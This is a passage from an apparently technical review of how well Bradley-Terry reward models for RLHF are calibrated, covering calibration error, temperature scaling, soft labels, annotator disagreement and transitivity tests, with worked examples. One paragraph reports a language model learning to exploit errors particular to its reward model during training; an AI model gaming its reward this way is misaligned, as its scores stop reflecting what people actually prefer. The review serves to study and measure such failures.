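| 60–70% | 65% | 250 | 150 | 60% | 5 points |
| 70–80% | 75% | 200 | 134 | 67% | 8 points |
| 80–90% | 85% | 150 | 111 | 74% | 11 points |
| 90–100% | 95% | 100 | 84 | 84% | 11 points |

The model is over-confident in every bin. Averaging the differences between predicted and observed win rates, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin, gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 6.2 points. The accuracy is 63.8 percent. The log loss is about 0.652 nats and the Brier score is about 0.226, only slightly better than the 0.693 and 0.25 of a model that always predicts 50 percent.

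Even a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 2.3 points on a sample this size, because each bin's observed win rate varies by chance. Splitting the same 1,000 pairs into 30 bins would raise that figure to about 6 points. An ECE therefore means little without the number of pairs and bins, and ECEs from different studies are comparable only if those numbers are similar.

### Calibration on people's own choices

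The clearest result for ordinary crowdworkers comes from Anthropic's data. Bai and colleagues compared how often crowdworkers chose the higher-scoring response at each reward gap with the rate that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. For reward models trained only on helpfulness data, the two matched very closely. Models trained on a mixture of helpful and harmless data were slightly under-confident, meaning that crowdworkers chose the higher-scoring response a little more often than predicted.

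Bai and colleagues published these results as plots, without ECE figures, so "very closely" is a judgement by eye. But they had tens of thousands of test pairs, so chance is unlikely to have hidden a large error. The result applies only to the pairs that remained after Anthropic dropped the weakest preferences. On the dropped pairs, where people presumably split more evenly, the same models may have been over-confident.

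Two openly available reward models needed more correction. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used them to get realistic win probabilities for a study of how to monitor and pay annotators. They applied a model from the Safe RLHF project to the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, and a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model to Skywork's own selection of public preference data.

They expected the models to be over-confident, so they corrected the predictions by histogram binning. They sorted half the pairs by predicted probability into 30 equal-sized bins and replaced each prediction with its bin's observed win rate. Each bin held more than 1,200 pairs, so the margin of error on its win rate was less than 3 percentage points. For both models, the corrected predictions matched the observed win rates on the other half of the pairs visibly better than the original predictions did.

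This is weaker evidence about human choices than Anthropic's, because language models supplied some of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, and each reward model came from the same group as the data it scored, so it had probably seen many of the labels in training. The uncorrected predictions might have been even less accurate on new pairs. After correction, most win probabilities were near 50 percent on PKU-SafeRLHF and far from 50 percent on the Skywork data, but memorised labels may explain part of that difference.

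### Why more label noise can lower the ECE

Shen and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback, then trained it again after reversing a random 30 percent of the labels. The ECE fell from 18.3 to 8.6 percentage points. They measured it on pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark whose creators had checked which response in each pair was better, so the drop doesn't show that the extra errors made the model better at predicting UltraFeedback's labels.

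The ECE fell because the original model was over-confident on RewardBench. As the previous section showed, reversing 30 percent of the labels moves the win probabilities that a model learns towards 50 percent. Suppose a model gives the responses it ranks higher an average win probability of 90 percent but is right on only 72 percent of the benchmark pairs, so its predictions are 18 points too high. After training on the flipped labels, the average prediction is about 66 percent. Shen and colleagues found that this much noise hardly affected accuracy on the benchmark, so the model may still be right on 72 percent of the pairs. Its predictions would then be 6 points too low, and the ECE would have fallen by two-thirds with no improvement in accuracy.

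If half of all labels are reversed, the training data contain no information about preferences, and the model's predictions are all around 50 percent. When each pair appears in both orders, the first response wins exactly half the time, so the model has an ECE near zero. Its log loss would be no better than that of predicting 50 percent for every pair, so a team should report ECE only alongside the log loss or the Brier score.

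### Benchmarks with settled answers

The Bradley-Terry model predicts the chance that a person will choose a response. Calibration on a benchmark like RewardBench instead concerns the chance that the response is correct, which is different whenever people can choose wrongly.

If 70 percent of annotators choose a correct answer over a persuasive wrong one, a perfect model of human choices gives the correct answer a 70 percent chance of winning. The benchmark counts the correct answer as the winner every time, so the model looks under-confident by 30 points on such pairs. If only 40 percent of annotators choose the correct answer, the same model gives the wrong answer a 60 percent chance of winning, and it looks badly over-confident because the benchmark always counts that answer as the loser. Neither result would be evidence against the Bradley-Terry model as a description of how people choose.

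Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2, which asks models to pick the best of four responses. They converted the models' scores into probabilities with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options. Each response's probability is the exponential of its score, divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four scores. If one response scores a point higher than three tied responses, it has a 73 percent chance of beating any one of them, but a 48 percent chance of being the best of the four.

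The better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate. Some correlation is expected when the answers are settled, because a model that is certain and always right has an ECE of zero. But people disagree in their choices, so a model that is always certain about them would be badly calibrated.

The correlation was strongest for safety prompts and for prompts that test whether a response stays on topic. It was weakest for mathematics and for instructions with precise requirements. Thies and colleagues suggest that a small slip can make a mathematical answer entirely wrong, so a score that reflects general quality is a poor guide to correctness, but they do not test this explanation. They also prove that good calibration on pairs does not in general guarantee good calibration on picking the best of several responses, or the reverse. A good result on RewardBench 2 would therefore not establish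 good pairwise calibration, even if people had supplied the labels.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports much lower calibration errors on RewardBench, but for a different kind of model. Instead of a single score, its models produce a probability for each rating from 1 to 9:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B, without reward training | 69.56% | 26.72% |
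| Trained to predict ratings | 81.04% | 10.62% |
| Also trained on labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" | 90.90% | 5.18% |

The ECE here measures how well the model places responses in the three quality levels, using labels that GPT-4o and people had verified. It does not involve win probabilities. The table also omits the Bradley-Terry model that the researchers trained on the same base model. They reported that its accuracy was 1.1 to 2.1 points lower across their benchmarks, but did not report its ECE. The figures therefore do not support the paper's general description of Bradley-Terry scores as uncalibrated.

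The Brier scores in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* measure whether a reward model is over-confident about its ranking of 20 language models. The paper's benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, compares that ranking with the one that human votes produce. The scores don't compare each predicted win probability with a vote, although the benchmark contains the Chatbot Arena votes described earlier and could in principle be used that way.

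Each language model appears in about 1,600 of the pairs, so errors on single pairs can cancel out. If the ranking depends only on which response scores higher in each pair, multiplying every score by ten would not change the ranking but would make the win probabilities far too extreme. These Brier scores are therefore no evidence for or against calibration on single choices. Calculating each reward model's log loss on the same votes could provide that evidence.

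### What good calibration proves

Training by maximum likelihood already adjusts the overall spread of the scores. Suppose a factor k multiplies every reward gap g. If y is 1 when the first response wins and 0 when it loses, and p is its predicted win probability, the log loss is lowest when

Σ (y − p) × g = 0

If favourites won less often than predicted across the whole dataset, shrinking every score would lower the loss. The last layer of a reward model can do this by reducing all its weights together. A fully trained model therefore cannot be too confident or too cautious overall on its training pairs. The same is true on similar held-out pairs, unless the model has memorised the training labels. Good average calibration is therefore largely evidence that training worked.

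Good calibration on held-out choices is weak evidence for the logistic curve. If 80 percent of people prefer A to B, a Bradley-Terry model can match that rate with a reward gap of 1.39, and a Thurstone-Mosteller model, which uses the normal curve, can match it with a gap of 0.84. When each response appears in only one pair, no other comparison constrains the gap, so a sufficiently flexible network could be perfectly calibrated with either curve.

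The check becomes more demanding when the same items appear in many comparisons. Thies and colleagues tested several methods on two datasets of rankings, one of movies and one on political subjects. A method that learned a separate probability for each pair of items was the best calibrated on pairs. When they converted its probabilities into a single Plackett-Luce score per item, calibration became poor. Models that learned Plackett-Luce scores directly were also generally poorly calibrated. These results show that a single score per item can cause errors that the usual RLHF dataset, with one comparison per response, would not reveal. They do not show that one score per response fails in RLHF data, because the conversion is approximate and the items were not chatbot responses.

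Poor calibration is also ambiguous, because the model may have memorised its training labels, the test pairs may differ from the training pairs, or the annotators may have changed. A team should rule these out before concluding that the Bradley-Terry formula fits the data poorly.

### What one temperature can repair

The simplest correction divides every reward gap by a constant T, called the temperature:

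P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)/T))

A temperature above 1 moves every prediction towards 50 percent, and one below 1 moves it away. The team chooses the value that minimises the log loss on one set of held-out pairs, then checks calibration on another set. In the worked example, the best temperature is about 1.67:

| Measure | Original scores | Gaps divided by 1.67 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.8% | 63.8% |
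| ECE | 6.2 points | 0.6 points |
| Log loss (nats) | 0.652 | 0.633 |
| Brier score | 0.226 | 0.221 |

The correction works so well because the invented model's gaps were all too wide by nearly the same factor. With real data, sampling error alone would leave an ECE of about 2 points. Anthropic's mixed models have the opposite error: they are slightly under-confident, and a temperature a little below 1 might remove most of that.

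A temperature cannot correct errors that go in opposite directions on different kinds of prompt. Suppose a model gives the favourite 80 percent in every chat pair and every mathematics pair, and the test set has equal numbers of both:

| Pairs | Predicted | Observed | Temperature needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 80% | 70% | 1.64 |
| Mathematics | 80% | 90% | 0.63 |
| Both together | 80% | 80% | 1.00 |

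The pooled ECE is zero, so the model appears to need no correction. Histogram binning would not help, because all the predictions fall into the same bin. The log loss is 0.50 nats, compared with 0.47 for a model that predicted the right rate for each kind of prompt, but the team would not know that 0.47 was possible unless it examined the two kinds of prompt separately. It should repeat the check for each type of prompt, for large and small differences in length, and for different groups of annotators, where there are enough pairs.

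Histogram binning does not keep the logistic curve, so it can correct some errors that a temperature cannot, such as win rates that level off below 100 percent because annotators sometimes make random errors. For example, it might turn a reward gap of 1 into a 65 percent win probability and a gap of 2 into 70 percent. If A is one point above B and B is one point above C, the corrected model predicts 65 percent for A over B, 65 percent for B over C, and 70 percent for A over C. No set of Bradley-Terry scores can produce those figures, because the two 65 percent wins imply 78 percent for A over C. So if binning improves the predictions where a temperature could not, the original scores did not fit the logistic curve.

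Reinforcement learning also needs a reward for each response, while histogram binning only provides probabilities for pairs. A temperature can rescale the rewards directly. Bai and colleagues trained their language models on the reward minus a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. Dividing the rewards by 1.67 would change the balance between reward and penalty as much as multiplying the penalty by 1.67.

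### When the responses change

Testing on held-out pairs measures calibration only for responses like those in the dataset. Reinforcement learning moves the language model towards responses with unusually high scores, few of which the reward model saw in training. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were less well calibrated at high scores, and believed the cause was a shortage of high-scoring training data.

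The models were also less accurate on pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold. A well-calibrated model could show the same drop, because two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores. The model should then give each response a chance near 50 percent of being preferred, and it will often pick the wrong one. Calibration is poor only if the observed win rate differs from the predicted one.

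In a further experiment, they split their data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a language model to maximise the score from the first reward model and tracked its score from the second. The two scores were close for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the first score was higher, which suggests that the language model had learned to exploit errors particular to the first reward model. The problem may be larger than the gap between the scores, because two reward models trained on the same kind of data can share errors.

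Bai and colleagues then compared the predictions with new human choices. Crowdworkers chatted with language models from different stages of training and chose between their responses. The researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. A one-point difference in reward equals about 174 Elo points. The predictions substantially overestimated how much the ratings would rise during training.

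Much of the overestimate arose because the predictions and the crowdworkers' tests used different conversations. For the predictions, the language model added a single response to an existing conversation, whereas in the crowdworkers' tests the models being compared had also written all the earlier replies. When Bai and colleagues scored the responses from the crowdworkers' conversations, the predicted ratings moved considerably closer to the real ones. Replacing those scores with a count of which response the reward model preferred made little further difference. So the remaining error came partly from the reward model preferring different responses than the crowdworkers did, not only from score gaps that were too wide.

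They also suspected that score differences might not add up across comparisons. If A leads B by two points and B leads C by two points, they expected people to prefer A over C less strongly than a four-point gap implies. That would violate the Bradley-Terry model, but this experiment cannot separate such a violation from the reward model's other errors.

Averaging the scores before converting them to a win rate can add to the overestimate, even when the prediction for every pair is right. Suppose a new language model scores the same as the old one on half the prompts and four points higher on the other half. Its average lead is two points, which converts to an 88 percent win rate. The real win rate is the average of 50 and 98 percent, or 74 percent. Calculating the win probability for each pair first and then averaging the probabilities avoids this error.

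To address this, Anthropic collected new comparisons from its latest language models and retrained the reward model about once a week. To test this approach, Bai and colleagues trained one language model with about 44,000 comparisons from the original data and another with the same number drawn equally from early, intermediate and recent models. Crowdworkers preferred the second model. Newer data therefore improved the final result, but the test didn't measure how much of the improvement came from better calibration.

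Measuring calibration after such a shift requires new human choices between the current model's responses. If the reward model predicts a 70 percent win rate for the responses it scores higher in 1,000 new pairs, the observed win rate will have a margin of error of about 3 points, which is small enough to detect a large overestimate. The team would have to repeat the measurement as training continues, because each round changes the responses.

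## Checking predictions on pairs with several annotators

One vote per pair can show that a model's 75 percent predictions are right on average, but not that they are right for any particular pair. Suppose everyone prefers A in one pair, people split evenly on another, and a reward model gives A a 75 percent chance in both:

| Pairs | People who prefer A | Predicted | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 100% | 75% | 25 points too low |
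| Evenly split | 50% | 75% | 25 points too high |
| Equal numbers of both | 75% | 75% | None |

The reward model has an ECE of zero on a test set with equal numbers of both kinds of pair. But it gives A the same 1.1-point lead in every pair, so reinforcement learning would push the language model equally hard towards a response that everybody prefers and one that half of people reject. Collecting several votes on each pair reveals this error.

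### Measuring the error

Two labels per pair are enough to estimate how large such errors are on average. The gap between the model's Brier score and the lowest score possible at agreement rate a is the average squared difference between its win probabilities and the pooled preference probabilities:

average squared error = Brier score − (1 − a)/2

In the example, two people always agree on the unanimous pairs and agree half the time on the others, so a is 75 percent. The lowest possible score is therefore 0.125. The model's Brier score is 0.1875, which is 0.0625 higher. The square root of that difference is 25 percentage points, the true size of the error.

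Finding out which pairs the model gets wrong takes more votes per pair. If 75 percent of people prefer A, four annotators will split three to one for A only 42 percent of the time. They will all choose A 32 percent of the time and split evenly 21 percent of the time. The standard error of the observed share preferring A is 22 percentage points with four votes and 9 with 25.

Because of this sampling error, even a perfect model would appear to make errors. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that comparing predictions with observed vote shares adds, on average, the same amount to the squared error whatever the model predicts. For a pair with n votes, this amount is p(1 − p)/n, where p is the pooled preference probability. A team can estimate it as s(1 − s)/(n − 1), where s is the observed share, then average the estimates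 over all pairs and subtract the result from the mean squared error.

The votes should also come from the people whose preferences matter. On MultiPref, which includes both expert and crowd votes, Jha found that three language model judges agreed with the crowd majority 4 to 7 points more often than with the expert majority. A reward model could also match one group's votes better than the other's.

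### Why annotators disagree

The most detailed study of pairs that divide annotators is by Zhang and colleagues, who used two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair and could call one response slightly or significantly better, or call a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each, who rated every response from 1 to 5. The researchers converted these ratings into preferences by treating a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger one as significant.

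Annotators preferred opposite responses, with at least one significant preference, on 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. A pair with a three-to-one vote can count as diverging in this sense. If 80 percent of people preferred response A on every pair, four annotators would still disagree 59 percent of the time, so the number of diverging pairs is not in itself evidence against the Bradley-Terry model.

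To find out why people disagreed, they read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories. Three of them then coded 50 more pairs from each to check that they applied the categories consistently. A pair could have several causes:

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
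| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| One response refuses and the other complies | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |

One underspecified prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one response the model introduced itself as a server, and in the other it displayed a command prompt. Both are reasonable readings of the request. In another example, annotators disagreed about the format of two comparisons of regional hot pots, one written as a numbered list and the other arranged under headings.

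Refusals matter much more in MultiPref, probably because some of its prompts come from Anthropic's harmlessness data. The mix of causes therefore depends on the prompts as well as the annotators.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences, not annotation errors, explain most disagreement. The table supports this, but not conclusively. With 100 pairs per dataset, a figure near 40 percent has a margin of error of about 10 points. Coders can also see easily that two responses differ in length, but it is much harder for them to tell whether length caused the disagreement. Coding a sample of pairs on which annotators agreed in the same way would show whether large differences in length are more common where people disagree.

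### What Bradley-Terry models predict on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on each dataset in two ways. One version learned from the majority label for each pair, and the other treated every annotator's vote as a separate training example. All the models started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table gives the average win probability of whichever response the model scored higher, on 500 held-out pairs from MultiPref and 576 from HelpSteer2:

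| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Most annotators called a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Diverging | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Strongly diverging | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |
| All pairs | 76.2% | 64.7% | 72.5% | 68.8% |

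In a strongly diverging pair, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

Training on every vote largely corrected the models' overall confidence. On MultiPref, the average prediction was 64.7 percent and the model matched 64.8 percent of individual votes. The model trained on majority labels matched 66.3 percent, about 10 points less than it predicted. On HelpSteer2, overconfidence fell from 4 points to 1. The comparison is rough because ties may count differently in the two figures, but training on majority labels should make a model overconfident. If 75 percent of people prefer A, the majority label from four annotators will be A 84 percent of the time when a coin toss settles even splits, and a model trained on those labels learns to predict 84 percent.

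With either kind of training, the MultiPref models failed to distinguish pairs that annotators agreed on from pairs that divided them. The all-votes model gave the response it favoured an average probability of 66.9 percent on agreed pairs and 66.3 percent on diverging ones. A perfect predictor would show a clear difference. If pooled preference probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, for example, it would average 84 percent on pairs where all four votes matched and 69 percent on the rest. By this rough yardstick, the all-votes model's probabilities are far too low on agreed pairs and about right on diverging ones. The majority-trained model is instead over-confident on diverging pairs. The HelpSteer2 models did slightly better, averaging 3 to 4 points higher on agreed pairs than on diverging ones.

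Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small reward gap identifies a strongly diverging pair. They used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a random strongly diverging pair has a smaller gap than a random pair from the comparison group. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The MultiPref models scored 0.458 with majority labels and 0.438 with all votes, and the HelpSteer2 models scored 0.482 and 0.489. Each test set had only about 70 strongly diverging pairs, so the margin of error is about 0.07 and none of the four results is clearly different from random guessing.

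Even a perfect predictor could not score 1, because some pairs split by chance. If preference probabilities were spread evenly, it would score about 0.80 at separating split votes from unanimous ones. The smallest gaps in the table are for pairs that most annotators called ties, where people saw little difference. But a gap near zero can mean either that people have no preference or that they have strong but opposing preferences, and the Bradley-Terry score is the same in both cases.

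### Training on soft labels

A soft label is the share of annotators who chose a response. After a three-to-one vote, it sets the training target at 75 percent, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.1, whereas a majority label sets the target at 100 percent. Halpern and colleagues point out that the usual log loss with soft labels is the correct Bradley-Terry likelihood for several votes. If every pair has the same number of votes and nobody declares a tie, training with this loss is equivalent to training on each vote separately. Zhang and colleagues' all-votes models therefore come close to a test of soft labels.

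*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* compared soft and majority labels on newer models. As expected, soft labels produced smaller reward gaps. The table shows the Brier scores of Bradley-Terry models with 3 billion parameters on human votes from Chatbot Arena, where always predicting 50 percent scores 0.25:

| Training data | Soft labels | Majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 0.236 | 0.295 |
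| HelpSteer3 | 0.267 | 0.285 |

Soft labels helped on both datasets, but only the MultiPref model did better than constant 50 percent predictions. On PersonalLLM, whose votes come from reward models rather than people, soft labels reduced the log loss on the Arena pairs from 1.251 to 0.729 nats, still worse than the 0.693 for constant 50 percent predictions. These results reflect a change of dataset as well as a change of labels. Because each Arena pair has only one vote, they also cannot show whether soft labels helped the models recognise pairs on which annotators disagree.

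For MultiPref, majority labels gave the better Brier score on RewardBench, 0.194 against 0.209. But RewardBench marks one response in each pair as correct, so this result does not show which labels better predict how annotators split between two responses.

Soft labels can also come from graded answers, such as "slightly better". *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) shows theoretically that graded labels reduce the model's Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily it can fit random noise, if they match the population's preference on average. In practice, meeting this condition requires deciding whether "slightly better" means that 60 or 80 percent of people would prefer that response.

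Collecting several votes for every training pair may still be a poor use of money. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained language model judges to state the share of people who would prefer a response. With a budget of 50,000 labels, they compared 5,000 pairs labeled ten times with 50,000 pairs labeled once. The judges learned from the repeated labels by imitating worked answers, and from the single labels by reinforcement learning. The table gives the average squared difference from the vote shares on 1,000 test pairs with ten votes each:

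| Base model | Ten labels per pair | One label, Brier reward | One label, logarithmic reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.097 | 0.076 | 0.093 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.114 | 0.089 | 0.119 |

Single labels did clearly better than repeated labels when the reward was based on the Brier score, and about equally well when it was based on the log loss. Li and colleagues credit the greater variety of prompts, but the change of training method may also have contributed. The result may not carry over to reward models trained on human choices, because all the votes came from a language model playing randomly chosen personas and the judges do not use the Bradley-Terry formula. It still suggests that teams can reserve most of their repeated labels for testing.

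### Predicting the spread as well as the score

Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict a mean and a variance for each response's reward, so that they could distinguish pairs on which annotators are indifferent from pairs on which they disagree. The difference between two responses' rewards then follows a normal distribution. They counted a difference smaller than 0.5 in either direction as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. They trained the model to match the probability of each outcome to the proportion of annotators who chose it.

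Suppose the average difference is zero, so each response has a 50 percent chance of scoring higher. The spread determines how people answer:

| Standard deviation of the difference | Tie | Slight preference, either way | Significant preference, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68% | 31% | Under 1% |
| 2 | 20% | 35% | 45% |

A Bradley-Terry model would give both pairs a reward gap of zero. The mean-and-variance model can identify the pair in the lower row as one that divides people. Zhang and colleagues flagged such pairs by comparing the difference in means with the two standard deviations, using a weight they tuned on separate data.

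| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, earlier training method | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, new training method | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |

The earlier method ignored ties and strength of preference and treated the two responses' rewards as independent. The new method detects diverging pairs better than chance without losing accuracy, but with an AUROC of 0.615, it still ranks a diverging pair below a non-diverging one about 38 percent of the time. A classifier that predicted the whole distribution of ratings did better than the new method on HelpSteer2, with an AUROC of 0.648 and an accuracy of 65.9 percent.

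Without ties or strength ratings, the variance is hard to estimate. A mean difference of 1 with a standard deviation of 1 gives the higher-scoring response an 84 percent chance of being chosen, and so does a difference of 2 with a standard deviation of 2. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so pairwise choices alone cannot determine the scale.

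To fix this, it proposes asking whether each response meets a low and a high standard of quality. Suppose the two standards are set at −1 and 1. If 84 percent of judgements place a response above the low standard and 16 percent above the high one, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If the figures are 69 and 31 percent, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2.

In the experiments, however, the answers came from splitting a single score, given by an external reward model or language model judge, at two thresholds. The learned variance may therefore reflect how hard that score is to predict rather than how much people disagree. With answers from one of the judges, the model trained on MultiPref had a Brier score of 0.239 on the Arena votes, no better than the soft-label Bradley-Terry model's 0.236. It did better than the Bradley-Terry model on HelpSteer3, with a score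 of 0.246 compared with 0.267. Comparing the predicted variances with the actual spread of votes would be a more direct test.

Halpern and colleagues instead represent disagreement with several reward models. Each model votes for the response it scores higher, and the prediction is the weighted share of votes. On held-out prompts from four datasets, two to four models together matched the annotators' split better than any single model that always predicts 0 or 100 percent. This does not show that ensembles predict splits better than Bradley-Terry win probabilities do, because a Bradley-Terry model can also easily beat a model that always predicts 0 or 100 percent. On an evenly split pair, for example, a prediction of 0 or 100 percent has a squared error of 0.25, while a Bradley-Terry model can reach zero by giving the responses equal scores.

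### Pairs judged by 25 people

With 25 votes per pair, sampling error is small enough to study individual pairs. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected data like this for open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They used 50 prompts with ten response pairs each, and 25 people compared each pair, for 12,500 choices in all. People also gave 18,750 ratings of single responses on a scale from 1 to 5.

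They compared the average human ratings with scores from 56 language models, six leading reward models and four language model judges. All three kinds of scorer correlated substantially less with the human ratings on items where annotators disagreed and on items of similar quality. Zhang and colleagues also found that models handle pairs that divide annotators badly, but they had far fewer votes per item.

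Part of the drop in correlation, however, comes from selecting contested pairs. Average human preferences on these pairs are all close to zero, so they vary less, which lowers the correlation even if the model's errors are no larger. For example, if the true quality differences between responses and the model's errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is 0.71. If the standard deviation of the quality differences is 0.5 instead, the correlation is 0.45.

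The disagreement measure for pairs also doesn't separate annotators who disagree from annotators who have no preference. It is 1 minus the more popular response's share of the 25 votes, with each tie counted as half a vote. If all 25 votes are ties, disagreement is at its maximum of 0.5, although everyone gave the same answer. Correlation also doesn't measure whether the predicted probabilities are accurate, because doubling every score changes the probabilities but not the correlation. Comparing each reward model's win probabilities with the 25 votes on each of the existing 500 pairs would test the Bradley-Terry fit directly.

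### Taste or too few votes?

Zhang and colleagues see their results as conflicting with reward modeling that treats disagreement as noise. If 40 percent of people reliably prefer short answers, their votes express a real preference, which a majority label erases. This is a good argument against majority labels but a weaker one against the Bradley-Terry formula, which describes the pooled share of choices. The formula gives both responses in an evenly split pair the same score, whether people differ in taste or choose at random.

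Most responses appear in only one pair, so the Bradley-Terry formula lets a network match the annotators' split on every pair. If the network gives the same score gap to pairs that annotators agreed on and pairs that divided them, the cause is more likely that the network didn't learn to tell them apart from the text than that the formula can't fit them.

Models that don't use the logistic formula also fail, which supports this explanation. Zhang and colleagues trained regression models to predict HelpSteer2 ratings directly, and the models' AUROC was also about 0.48. A language model judge named a winner about as often in diverging MultiPref pairs (73.8 percent) as in agreed ones (73.1 percent).

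A shortage of votes doesn't fully explain this either, because the mean-and-variance models learned something about disagreement from the same annotators. These models had the advantages of an extra output for each response and training on ties and strength of preference. On HelpSteer2, the earlier version, trained without those labels, reached 0.573, close to the new version's 0.582, so the extra output seems to help by itself. On MultiPref, the new training method made more difference. Using a single score therefore makes divisive pairs harder to find, even if it can represent every share of votes.

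Simulated votes could show how much the number of votes matters. A team could take scores from an existing reward model, use the Bradley-Terry formula to draw four votes for each MultiPref pair, and train a new model on those votes. If the new model also failed to distinguish split pairs from unanimous ones, data of this size would be too noisy for the task even when the formula is exactly right. If it succeeded, the failure on human votes would need another explanation. Training on increasing numbers of real votes would be a second check, since a shortage of data should matter less as the dataset grows.

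Finding out whether the disagreement is a matter of taste requires asking the same people again, as in the earlier example of a 70/30 split. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices cannot settle this. It adds that people may also consider the responses equal and guess, which a tie option would reveal. The paper also shows that, with repeated labels, the rate at which different people disagree minus the rate at which people contradict themselves is exactly the part of the disagreement due to stable differences between people.

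The expert judgements in *SciArena* suggest that roughly two-thirds of the disagreement between experts was stable, since different experts disagreed 18 percent of the time and individuals contradicted their earlier choice 6 percent of the time. The share was about four-fifths in the humanities and social sciences and about a third in healthcare, though each of these two estimates rests on only 100 pairs. All these shares would be too high if experts remembered their first answers.

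This method works better for a whole dataset than for single pairs. Saravanan and colleagues prove a guarantee for sorting disagreement into taste, noise and hidden ties. For one pair and an allowed error of 0.1, it requires about 15,000 repeated judgements and about 61,000 single ones in the worst case. Averaging over pairs requires far fewer judgements. If a different person and the original annotator each relabeled 400 pairs, a difference like the 12 points in *SciArena* would have a margin of error of about 4 points.

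## Testing the single score and the logistic curve

Testing whether each response has a single score requires at least three responses to the same prompt, all compared with one another. If the pairs have no response in common, any pattern of votes is consistent with single scores.

### What a single score implies for three responses

The log-odds of A over B are the natural logarithm of the odds that A wins. In the Bradley-Terry model they equal the reward gap, rA − rB. Around any three responses the scores cancel:

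(rA − rB) + (rB − rC) + (rC − rA) = 0

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of A over B, of B over C and of C over A must add up to zero. Conversely, if this cycle-sum condition holds for every three responses to a prompt, C can be given a score of zero and every other response a score equal to its log-odds against C. The logistic curve then converts the differences between those scores into the exact win rates. The condition therefore covers everything the model claims about pooled preferences among the responses to one prompt. Three responses give one independent condition to check, four give three, and ten give 36.

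*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* gives a simple case that the Bradley-Terry model cannot fit. Three responses form a circle in which each beats the next two times in three. Each win has odds of 2 to 1, so its log-odds are log 2, or 0.69, and the log-odds around the circle sum to 3 log 2, or 2.08. The best Bradley-Terry scores for this circle are all equal and predict 50 percent for every pair. Their log loss is 0.693 nats, compared with 0.637 for a predictor that uses the true rates. The best ranking of the three responses gets one pair the wrong way round, so it matches only 56 percent of choices, while a predictor that treats each pair separately would match 67 percent.

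The same figures arise if a third of people always rank the responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Each person's ranking is consistent, yet majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This is Condorcet's paradox, known since the eighteenth century.

### Separating the score from the curve

If the sum is not zero, the single score and the logistic curve cannot both be right, but the single score may still be. Strong stochastic transitivity, a weaker condition, helps show which assumption is wrong. It requires that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Any model in which the win probability rises with the score gap meets this condition, because the gap between A and C is at least as wide as either of the others. One example is the Thurstone-Mosteller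 model, which uses a normal curve.

Suppose A beats B 73 percent of the time and B beats C 73 percent of the time:

| A beats C | Sum of log-odds | Strong stochastic transitivity | What could fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 0 | Holds | Bradley-Terry |
| 80% | 0.61 | Holds | A single score with another curve |
| 65% | 1.38 | Fails | No single score, whatever the curve |
| 45% | 2.20 | Fails | No single score; majorities form a cycle |

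The earlier example, in which misclicks limit every win rate to 95 percent, is the same kind of failure as the one in the 80 percent row. The single score still works, and only the curve needs to change.

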